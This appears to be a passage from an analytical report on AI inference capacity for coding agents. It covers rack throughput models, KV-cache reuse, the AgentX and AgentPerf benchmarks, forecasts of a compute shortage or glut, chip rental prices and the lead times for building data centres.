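| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, the rack spends most of the cycle reading weights, so extra users add little time. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, so total output stops rising and each new user slows down everyone else. The threshold is uncertain even within the model, because Epoch AI's derivation uses 0.3B for the decode arithmetic in one place and 0.5B in another. The lower figure would move the threshold to about 1,090 users.

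### Fitting the model to real runs

No real rack reaches these speeds, partly because chips lose time passing data to one another. Epoch AI therefore compared its predictions with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, from SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX benchmark. It adjusted three numbers until the predictions fitted the measurements as closely as possible:

- The chips achieve 65% of their specified arithmetic speed.
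- They achieve 30% of their specified memory speed.
- Each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

The estimate also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. This can triple decode speed when memory is the limit, but it doesn't help with prefill. Together, the adjustments cut the rack's estimated output from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

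The largest runs in the data used much less hardware than a full 72-chip rack, so the estimate for a rack is an extrapolation. Before the adjustments, the model overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, although the error was smaller in the runs with the highest output.

Epoch AI then extended its estimate to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. It estimated that there were 3.4 million of them in about 48,000 racks, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time. It assumed that users accept no less than 35 tokens per second. The last two columns show its totals divided by the number of racks and by that minimum speed.

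| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Output tokens per second, average rack | Requests at once, average rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,000 | 300 |

The totals would be lower for the largest models. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5, for example. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which SemiAnalysis puts in the same range as Claude Fable 5.

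### Why long contexts cut capacity so sharply

A request with 128,000 input tokens is 16 times as long as one with 8,000. The arithmetic that uses the model's weights also grows 16-fold, because it is the same for every token. But attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the length, which makes it 256 times as large.

At 8,000 tokens, attention takes only about 0.3 milliseconds of the 1 millisecond of prefill per user. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes about 75 milliseconds and the rest of prefill takes 11, so prefill needs about 86 times as much arithmetic. Capacity falls only about 40-fold, partly because the work of writing the answer grows more slowly.

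Longer contexts also make batching less useful. At 25,000 input tokens, the rack in the idealised model reaches its maximum output with only 130 users, because their prefill already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

### What changes when agents reuse their context

The estimate for long contexts assumes that the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats each request as a single turn. An agent's next request mostly repeats the last one, so a rack that has kept the KV cache needs to process only the new tokens.

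*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark built on this pattern. The benchmark replays 393 Claude Code sessions that the firm's staff recorded. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and a system can read more than 95% of the input from its cache.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much this reuse helps. The table shows how long a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 would take to serve the median AgentX request, after the adjustments for real-world efficiency.

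| | Nothing reused | 95% reused |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for prefill | 160 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Reading the KV cache during decode | 13 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

Without reuse, arithmetic is the limit by a wide margin. With reuse, reading the cache takes longer than prefill, and the rack can handle about 12 times as many requests. The calculation leaves out the time spent reading weights, the arithmetic for decode, and speculative decoding, which would reduce the reading because one pass can produce several tokens.

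Epoch AI's figure of 500 million tokens per second is therefore probably much too low for agents whose context stays in the cache. It is more realistic for a request that arrives after the cache has expired, or for a subagent that starts by reading a lot of new text.

### Finding room for the cache

Reuse works only if the system still has the cache when the agent sends its next request. Kimi K2.6's KV cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so the median AgentX context needs 5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, and after loading the weights it has room for about 2,600 such contexts. That total has to include agents waiting for a tool to finish. In the AgentX sessions, the median wait between requests was 3.8 seconds, but about 10% lasted over a minute.

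Analysts often judge whether a chip suits a task by comparing its arithmetic speed with its memory speed, as Epoch AI's model does. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that this approach leaves out the amount of memory, a third limit that is extremely important for agents.

The AgentX results show how much the amount of HBM matters. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, on servers with eight B200 or eight B300 chips. The B300 has about 50% more HBM.

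| | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 196 | 384 |
| Tokens of context that fit in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
| Input found in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Input found in the server's ordinary memory | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

The B300 server has 50% more memory than the B200 server but held almost twice as much context, because the weights take up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which fill 0.8 terabytes at four bits each. That leaves roughly 0.7 of the B200 server's 1.5 terabytes for the cache, and 1.5 of the B300 server's 2.3.

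When HBM is full, a system can move older caches to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper, or to solid-state drives. Quilici and colleagues report one test in which loading the cache for 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it. But on Nvidia's H200, an older chip with less HBM, relying on ordinary memory made the delays unreasonable as the number of users grew.

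Nexithon Technologies reports that WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested solid-state drives by running 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300 chips. When the system could use only HBM, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing context it had already processed. Adding a shared store of drives raised output per chip 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells storage systems, and the comparison overstates the drives' benefit for the many systems that already use ordinary memory as a backup to HBM.

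Software can also waste the cache. If a server divides the cache among its chips, each request has to go to the chip that holds its session's history. In one AgentX test on GB200 chips, requests often went to the wrong chip, so the system reused only 28.8% of the context when it could have reused 96%. In another test, AMD's serving software at first reused 5.6% of the context. It found most of the matching text but discarded it because a small part of the stored state was missing. A fix raised reuse to 96%.

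### AgentX results

AgentX replays its sessions, including the pauses and subagents, against one system at a time. SemiAnalysis repeats the hour-long test with more and more sessions at once and records the output per chip, speed for each user and wait for the first token. The sessions' content is artificial to protect employees' privacy, but their lengths, timing and repetition follow the originals.

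The sessions come from a single company whose staff use AI heavily, so other companies' agents may carry less context. The benchmark also caps pauses at five minutes, which makes caches easier to keep than they would be for users who take longer breaks.

Most of the large gains that companies have announced come from Nvidia. Nvidia gives these for the AgentX sessions, all in output per megawatt:

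| Newer system | Older system | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack | H200 server | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 15 times |
| GB300 rack | H200 server | Kimi K3 | up to 80 times |
| Vera Rubin rack | GB300 rack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 30 times |

The gain of up to 30-fold is for users who each receive 160 tokens per second, over four times the speed that Epoch AI assumed. At high speeds an older system can serve only a few users, which makes the newer one look much better. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) also states that Nvidia took the Vera Rubin measurements itself. The 80-fold gain depends on an unusually large model, Kimi K3, which doesn't fit even on a server with eight B200s, and B200s have more memory than H200s. Quilici and colleagues also say that developers haven't focused on tuning the software to run Kimi K3 on chips of the H200's generation.

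In Amazon's first results, from late November, its Trainium3 chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 on GLM-5.2/5.3, a model with 744 billion weights. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) notes that Nvidia's system returned its first token sooner. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, adds that the figures are a preview and don't include Vera Rubin.

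Rankings can change in weeks because each result depends on the software as well as the chip. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM, a widely used serving program, put the B200 ahead. In November, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reported that the company's tuning had tripled the peak output of B200s compared with vLLM, on a smaller DeepSeek model. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but even a provider whose output per chip rose by only half would need a third fewer chips for the same work.

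### Agents per megawatt

A data-centre owner with a fixed power supply wants to know how many agents each megawatt can serve. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis, measures this directly. It replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and keeps adding agents until the system misses a target for speed or waiting time. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

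| Level | Output tokens per second for each agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 | 3 seconds |

A system passes if at least 75% of requests reach the target speed and 95% start in time. This prevents a vendor from reporting a high total when every agent runs slowly.

In the June launch results, a GB300 rack served 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per chip, while H200s served 2,600 per megawatt, or 1.4 per chip, Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At 57.5 agents per chip, a full GB300 rack would serve about 4,100 agents, close to the 3,600 requests at 25,000 input tokens in Epoch AI's model. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed a smaller model, which raises its estimate, and no reuse of context, which lowers it.

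*NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives a higher figure for the GB300 rack of 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, compared with 3,551 for AMD's MI355X. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the chips, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the AMD and H200 systems and warns that they may have more room for improvement.

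The megawatts in these figures cover only the chips and their HBM, not processors, networking or cooling. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a site would serve at most about half as many agents per megawatt, or some 31,000 on the launch figure. A one-gigawatt site filled with GB300 racks could serve up to about 31 million agents at a time.

That number applies to agents with fairly short contexts. AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 input tokens, less than a fifth of the AgentX median. Agents with contexts as long as AgentX's would each need about five times as much memory, so the same site would serve far fewer of them.

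### Why newer chips gain more on agents than on arithmetic

A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s when measured in H100-equivalents, which count only arithmetic performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index models how much inference each chip could do on set workloads and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s on agent work.

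Much of the difference comes from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so an eight-chip server has 640. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 of those, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for KV caches. In a GB300 rack, 72 chips share a single copy of the weights and have about 280 gigabytes left per chip, 16 times as much. The GB300 rack can therefore serve many more agents in one batch, so each agent accounts for a smaller share of the time spent reading weights.

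The links between chips determine how many can share the weights efficiently. The GB300 rack joins 72 chips, while a standard B300 server joins eight of essentially the same kind. The Index reports about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip for the rack as for the server.

The AgentPerf results show an even larger gain from new chips. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200, even though the H200 is an improved H100 with more memory. Some of that gap probably comes from Nvidia's tuning of the GB300 system.

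But the advantage of a large rack depends on the model. Quilici and colleagues found that on MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, eight-chip B200 and B300 servers produced more output per dollar than the corresponding 72-chip racks. A smaller model leaves room for caches even on a small server. The racks also cost more, and the software that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck.

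Counting H100-equivalents understates how quickly the capacity to run agents is growing, because recent sales consist mostly of chips with more memory and faster links. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

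## Whether demand is outrunning supply

Computing power for agents is short when customers want more tokens at current prices than providers' chips can produce. Providers then have to ration use or raise prices. In a glut, chips sit idle unless providers cut prices.

Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that a shortage was likely near. In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which summarises a later report by the same group, warned of a possible glut by the end of 2027. Both could happen, one after the other. But the first forecast relies on token use, which was growing about tenfold a year, and the second on revenue, which was growing fivefold.

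### How many tokens developers might want

Epoch AI estimated potential demand from two companies whose staff use AI heavily. Meta's 60 trillion tokens in a month came to about 24 million per employee per day. At 25 input tokens per output token, roughly 1 million of those were output. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day. If most of the input comes from the cache, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens on Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million on the cheaper Kimi K2.6, with the accompanying input included.

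In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47% of developers used AI daily. If that share holds for the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 14 million of them use AI daily.

| If every daily user matched | Output tokens per person per day | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| The average Meta employee | 1 million | 160 million |
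| An Apple engineer spending $300 on Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 820 million |
| An Apple engineer spending $300 on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion. The top of the range is based on a spending limit, as if everybody reached it. The bottom includes tokens that Meta's staff used to climb a leaderboard, and it depends heavily on the ratio of input to output. In the logs described earlier, coding agents read between 134 and 760 tokens for each one they wrote. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the Meta figure would fall from 160 million to about 19 million.

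The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only software engineers. Some people, such as OpenAI's researchers, already use far more than Apple's limit allows.

The case for a shortage depends even more on how fast token use grows. Epoch AI based its tenfold rate on Google's token counts and Exponential View's estimate of the world total. Low (2026) reports that use of OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. That is a similar pace, between seven- and ninefold a year. Google's latest counts show slower yearly growth, 6.7-fold across all its services and 4.6-fold for its API.

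### When demand would overtake capacity

Suppose that demand starts at D tokens per second and grows tenfold a year, while capacity starts at S and grows 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI projected. After t years demand is D × 10ᵗ and capacity is S × 3.4ᵗ. They are equal when:

t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4)

The table applies this to the three capacity estimates for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips.

| Input tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Crossover if demand is 4 billion | Crossover if demand is 200 million |
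|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | already passed | 10 months |

At a capacity of 6 billion, demand overtakes supply in five months to three years. The range is wide because the highest demand estimate is 20 times the lowest, and each doubling of the estimate brings the date forward by about eight months.

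The starting date is also imprecise, because the capacity figures count chips sold by the end of 2025 while the demand estimate uses reports from spring 2026. Adding five months of capacity growth to align them would delay each crossover by almost six months.

Other adjustments would bring the crossover forward. The demand estimate is an average over 24 hours, but most people work during the day. If demand at the busiest hour were twice the average, providers would run short about eight months earlier. Providers also need chips for research. In an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert who cofounded Epoch AI, cites reports that research and development took up about 60% of computing power. If only 40% of the chips served customers, the crossover would come another ten months sooner. On the other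 hand, the capacity estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

### Total tokens and output tokens

Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter comes to about 5 billion per second. That figure can't be compared directly with the capacity estimates of 6 billion and 500 million per second, because it includes input tokens and they count only output. Comparing them anyway would make the chips look nearly full at the higher capacity and suggest a tenfold shortage at the lower one.

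| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens per second within the 5 billion | Capacity | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 560 million | 20 billion | 3% |
| 25 | 190 million | 6 billion | 3% |
| 128 | 39 million | 500 million | 8% |

Epoch AI converted Google's traffic from 1.2 billion tokens per second to about 130 million output tokens per second. But it compared Exponential View's total with output capacity without converting it first, which made the chips look much busier than they were.

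On these figures, the world was using at most 10% of its capacity in early 2026. Not all of the rest was spare, because many customers use models larger than Kimi K2.6, which need more computing power per token, and some of the chips sold were not yet running or were being used for research. Still, the token totals alone don't show a shortage. The argument for one depends on rapid growth continuing and on estimates of what developers would use if they all worked like the heaviest users.

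### Several growth rates for the same chips

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, close to the 3.4-fold projection from May, and grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. It also reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

These figures are consistent, because a total keeps growing quickly for a while after additions slow down. In this invented example, additions grow sixfold once and then 2.5-fold a year:

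| Year | Added | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7.0-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

A multi-year average therefore overstates how fast the total is growing now. Additions may have slowed further, but Epoch AI found that the apparent slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

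The most relevant figure is the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, which takes into account memory as well as arithmetic. But part of that growth comes from moving agents from small servers to large racks, which a provider can do only once.

The next table shows how much the growth rates matter, starting from a capacity of 6 billion output tokens per second.

| Yearly growth in demand | Yearly growth in capacity | Crossover if demand is 4 billion | Crossover if demand is 200 million |
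|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.6-fold | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 6.7-fold | 4.6-fold | 13 months | 9 years |
| 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold | never | never |

If demand grows tenfold, the date it outruns supply is fairly similar whichever supply figure we use. If demand grows only as fast as Google's API volume did, capacity for agents keeps up indefinitely.

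Comparing demand with supply requires knowing how fast demand is growing for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, which nobody has measured. Growth in token counts probably overstates this, because many customers have moved to cheaper models that use less computing power per token.

### Work for hundreds of millions of agents

Li and Bye started with high-bandwidth memory because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. They used actual and projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40 hours.

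| | Most capable models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | roughly 33–167 million | 1.9 billion |
| Equivalent in full-time workers' hours | 140–700 million | 8 billion |

The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison covers only hours, and an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person.

The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on short contexts if it comes from tests like AgentPerf. Mujtaba reports 57.5 agents per GB300, so projected hardware that could run 1.9 billion agents would amount to about 33 million chips. Contexts as long as those in AgentX need about five times as much memory, which might reduce the number of agents to around 400 million.

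Running the agents is worthwhile only if somebody pays for the work. Li and Bye assumed that a fifth of the computing power would earn revenue at current API prices, which would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so the hardware could support several times that revenue.

In a reader comment on the article, Duane McMullen objected to its use of current API prices because prices have been falling by about half every quarter. Cheaper tokens would attract more use, but OpenRouter's latest measure suggests that they would raise revenue only slightly. Developers could therefore run their chips at full capacity and still earn too little to justify buying them.

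Reviewers' time could also limit demand. A fifth of the capacity for top models could run agents for as many hours as 28–140 million full-time workers work. If agents worked at human speed and reviewing a task took 27% as long as doing it, as in GDPval, checking all their work would take 8–38 million full-time reviewers. Faster agents would need more reviewers, unless people checked only a sample.

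The opposing argument is that people can find uses for a great many agents. If all American knowledge workers used agents for as many hours as OpenAI's research staff did in August, they would need agents equivalent to 310 million full-time workers, well within Li and Bye's range. However, at the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day, they would use about $15 trillion of inference over 250 working days. A glut is therefore quite plausible at current prices, even if people would use all the agents at a much lower price.

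Delays could also prevent a glut. Li and Bye note that the data centres the chips need may not be ready when the chips are.

### Who runs short first

One company can be short of chips while another has plenty. Most of the world's AI computing power was outside the leading laboratories in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic had expanded faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

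Companies that run short of computing capacity can rent it from those with some to spare, even competitors. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) describes rivals forming alliances to get computing power. Such deals move existing capacity to where customers want it most, but they don't add any.

Heim explains that companies don't order plenty of capacity in advance because nobody can forecast demand precisely, and data centres are so expensive that unused capacity is a huge loss. A company that guesses too low can only ration what it has until new capacity arrives.

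### How users notice a shortage

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude complained that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster during peak hours, Scientific American reports. Anthropic also offered incentives to work at quieter times.

Subscription limits that apply only at peak hours are better evidence of a chip shortage than limits that apply all day. The electricity to serve a token costs the provider about the same at any hour, so the main reason to discourage use in the afternoon is that the chips are already fully used. A provider may tighten an all-day limit even when chips are plentiful, because heavy users on a flat subscription can cost more than they pay.

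Anthropic's service also became less reliable. Alderson, a developer who blogs about AI, recorded 98.92% uptime for the Claude website over 30 days in March, which amounts to almost eight hours of disruption. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on Opus 4.6, temporarily removed older models from Claude Code and turned off suggested prompts. Its staff blamed growth that was "genuinely hard to forecast". Alderson acknowledges that a sudden wave of people leaving ChatGPT could have caused the problem.

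Alibaba, like Anthropic, struggled to meet demand. The head of Alibaba Cloud said in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers as fast as customer demand was growing. In March, according to Alderson, its large Qwen3.5 model produced a median of 6 tokens per second on OpenRouter, far below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum for acceptable use.

Companies short of chips also drop products or decide not to build them. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex each week was rising to 4 million. Tunguz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" over projects the company wasn't pursuing because it lacked computing power. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic had limited its newest model to about forty organisations, though this is weaker evidence of a capacity shortage because security was part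 of the reason.

AI companies can also save computing power by giving people a smaller model. ChatGPT's Auto mode selects a model for each question, and Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet its default. Heim compares using a top model for simple questions to asking Albert Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. A smaller model may answer easy questions just as well, but an agent using one could fail more often on long tasks.

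Customers can sometimes pay to avoid the wait, as with Codex's Fast Mode, or get a discount for accepting one through batch processing. BCG, a consultancy, expects providers to also raise prices when demand peaks. Heim believed in the spring that providers preferred usage limits, which let everybody use the service, but would eventually charge more.

Since then, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have cut some of their prices. A company short of chips has little reason to encourage more use by cutting prices, unless each token has become cheaper to serve. Efficiency has improved enough to make that plausible, so the cuts don't rule out a chip shortage.

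### What a chip costs to rent

The price of renting AI chips, which shows what companies will pay for computing power before software turns it into tokens, rose sharply in early 2026. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April that rents for Nvidia's H100 chips had risen about 30% since November. Rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to Tunguz, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

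Prices for the autumn come from several measures:

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Measure | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | H100 | Index of transactions | $2.74 |
| 12–18 October | H100 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| 28 November | B200 | Implied price | $9.52 |
| 28 November | B300 | Implied price | $10.85 |

The October figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher than the transaction price for the same chip at about the same time, so switching between these measures can easily look like a change in the market.

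The November figures are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 rent of $9.52 is more than twice the spring figure of $4.08, but the two figures may measure different things. A 29% gap between measures would explain only a small part of the increase. B300 rents fell by 5.7% that week while B200, H100 and H200 rents rose, but one week is too short to show a trend.

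On Epoch AI's index, a B300 in a standard server does roughly 13 times as much agent work as an H100, but at these prices it rents for only about four times as much. A company running agents on H100s would therefore pay about three times as much for the same work. People who still rent H100s may be using them for something else, or may be unable to get newer chips.

Rents are rising even though manufacturers are adding chips quickly, which suggests that demand has grown faster than supply. This doesn't show that agents are earning the money to pay those rents, because much of the demand may come from developers using investors' money to train models.

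### A market in future rents

A buyer who signs a three-year contract to rent chips is safe if rents rise but overpays if they collapse. Futures are contracts that settle against a price at a later date. Transformer, a publication about AI, explains that they could protect companies renting out chips against a crash in rents and AI developers against a rise, without any chips changing hands.

CME, the American futures exchange, planned to launch futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs on 5 October (Dina (2026), *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). It missed that date because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) hadn't approved them, according to Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In late October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar (2026),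 *CME on Track for Record Year*). The CFTC's review of two rental contracts ran until 9 November, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*.

A busy futures market would also produce a public forecast of chip rents. If contracts for late 2027 traded far below current rents, traders would be expecting a glut, or at least much cheaper chips. The forecast would be hard to interpret because each chip loses value as better ones appear. Traders also can't smooth out the price by storing computing power, as they can with oil.

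### What would change each side's mind

A shortage would look less likely if rents for the newest chips fell for several months, by a consistent measure, while agent use kept growing. Falling H100 rents would be weaker evidence, because old chips usually lose value. Other signs would be providers dropping their peak-hour limits and cutting the price of their best models. Alderson adds the possibility of a very large improvement in tokens produced per watt. Something like this is already under way, since capacity for agents is growing much faster than arithmetic capacity.

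Revenue growth in 2027 will help test whether a glut is coming. Fivefold growth to $1 trillion by the end of that year implies revenue of about $200 billion at the end of 2026. To reach the $2.6–5.3 trillion that Li and Bye calculate, revenue would have to grow 13- to 26-fold in 2027. Growth well above fivefold in the first half of the year would weaken the case for a glut, especially if it came from companies that had measured their returns and then raised their employees' limits. The case would also weaken if customers signed long contracts at rising prices just as large numbers of Rubin chips became available.

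Idle chips would be the most direct evidence of a glut, but owners rarely publish how busy their chips are. An early sign might be companies trying to sublet capacity they had reserved. A rising token count wouldn't distinguish a glut from a shortage, because the count can rise in a shortage as customers move to smaller models, and in a glut as providers cut prices to keep their chips busy.

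## Why data centres take years to build

A company can start thousands of agents within minutes if it has enough free chips to run them. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that they found a solution in 88 hours. But a large data centre takes about two years to build, and connecting it to the grid can take much longer. Today's capacity therefore depends on what companies expected to need several years ago.

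### From an empty field to working chips

Most of the lead times in this table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

| Step | Recent lead time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines, if the site needs them | about 5 years |
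| Construction | just over 1 year to about 3.6 years |
| A new chip factory, if existing ones are full | about 2 years |
| Fitting out a finished building | about 5 months |

The construction times are for large sites that Epoch AI tracks, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI assumes five months for fitting out when it works out dates for sites.

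A developer first needs land, local permits and a source of power. In the US, companies plan their largest sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and less red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The IEA finds that about 65% of the capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters of data centres, which have good grids and skilled workers. But data centres already use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in some of these clusters, which makes it harder to add more.

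The developer then applies for a grid connection. The grid operator studies whether its network can carry the load and which lines or substations it would have to upgrade. In Texas, the connection queue for large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts.

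Transformers convert the grid's high voltage to one the site can use. Gas turbines generate power at some sites, and in the new power stations that utilities need to supply the others. Data centres compete with other buyers for these turbines. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 gigawatts a year for the whole world, and American buyers alone ordered roughly 54 gigawatts in 2025. Only about 10% of that was directly for data centres, but another 24 gigawatts went to states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing fast.

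While contractors put up the building, the developer has to secure chips. Factories make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory separately, then join them in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip.

Once the roof is on, workers install the racks, connect the network and get the power and cooling running. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this, or longer if its images show that the cooling or power equipment hasn't arrived.

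Developers can do many of these steps at the same time, so the slowest one determines the opening date. Suppose construction takes 18 months, transformers take 30 and the grid connection takes 60. If the developer starts all three on the same day, the site opens after five years, even if the building is finished six months sooner. If the site already has a connection and the developer ordered the transformers a year before construction starts, it can open 18 months after that start. The fastest projects are quick largely because someone arranged the power supply before construction began.

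### New Carlisle, from announcement to a gigawatt

Amazon announced a data-centre campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, in April 2024. Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI has estimated its computing power over time from satellite images and permits:

| Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2025 | 0 |
| 23 June 2025 | 300,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | 470,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | 690,000 |
| 21 June 2026 (projected) | 820,000 |
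| 17 March 2028 (projected) | 1.7 million |

The first buildings on the campus began operating about 14 months after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that after 23 months the campus had the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s, with around 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. The real lead time was probably longer, since a company usually arranges land and power before it announces a project.

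The dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers when a building starts operating from its roof, cooling equipment and official documents. The jump to 300,000 chips therefore doesn't mean that Amazon switched them all on in six weeks. Epoch AI also uses its estimates of a site's cooling to work out how much power the site has. Those cooling estimates could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, though they were almost exactly right in the two cases it could check.

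Amazon opened the campus in stages, which shortens the delay for each stage. A company that has the land, permits and grid connection can decide on the next building when it knows more about demand.

### Memory now, power later

Packaging was one of the steps that limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, and from the second half of that year memory limited it too. The IEA reports that a leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

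Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. Manufacturers are building new factories, but the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to a December report in Android Authority that cited the market researcher IDC. IDC expects this to help raise the average price of a smartphone by about 29% in 2026.

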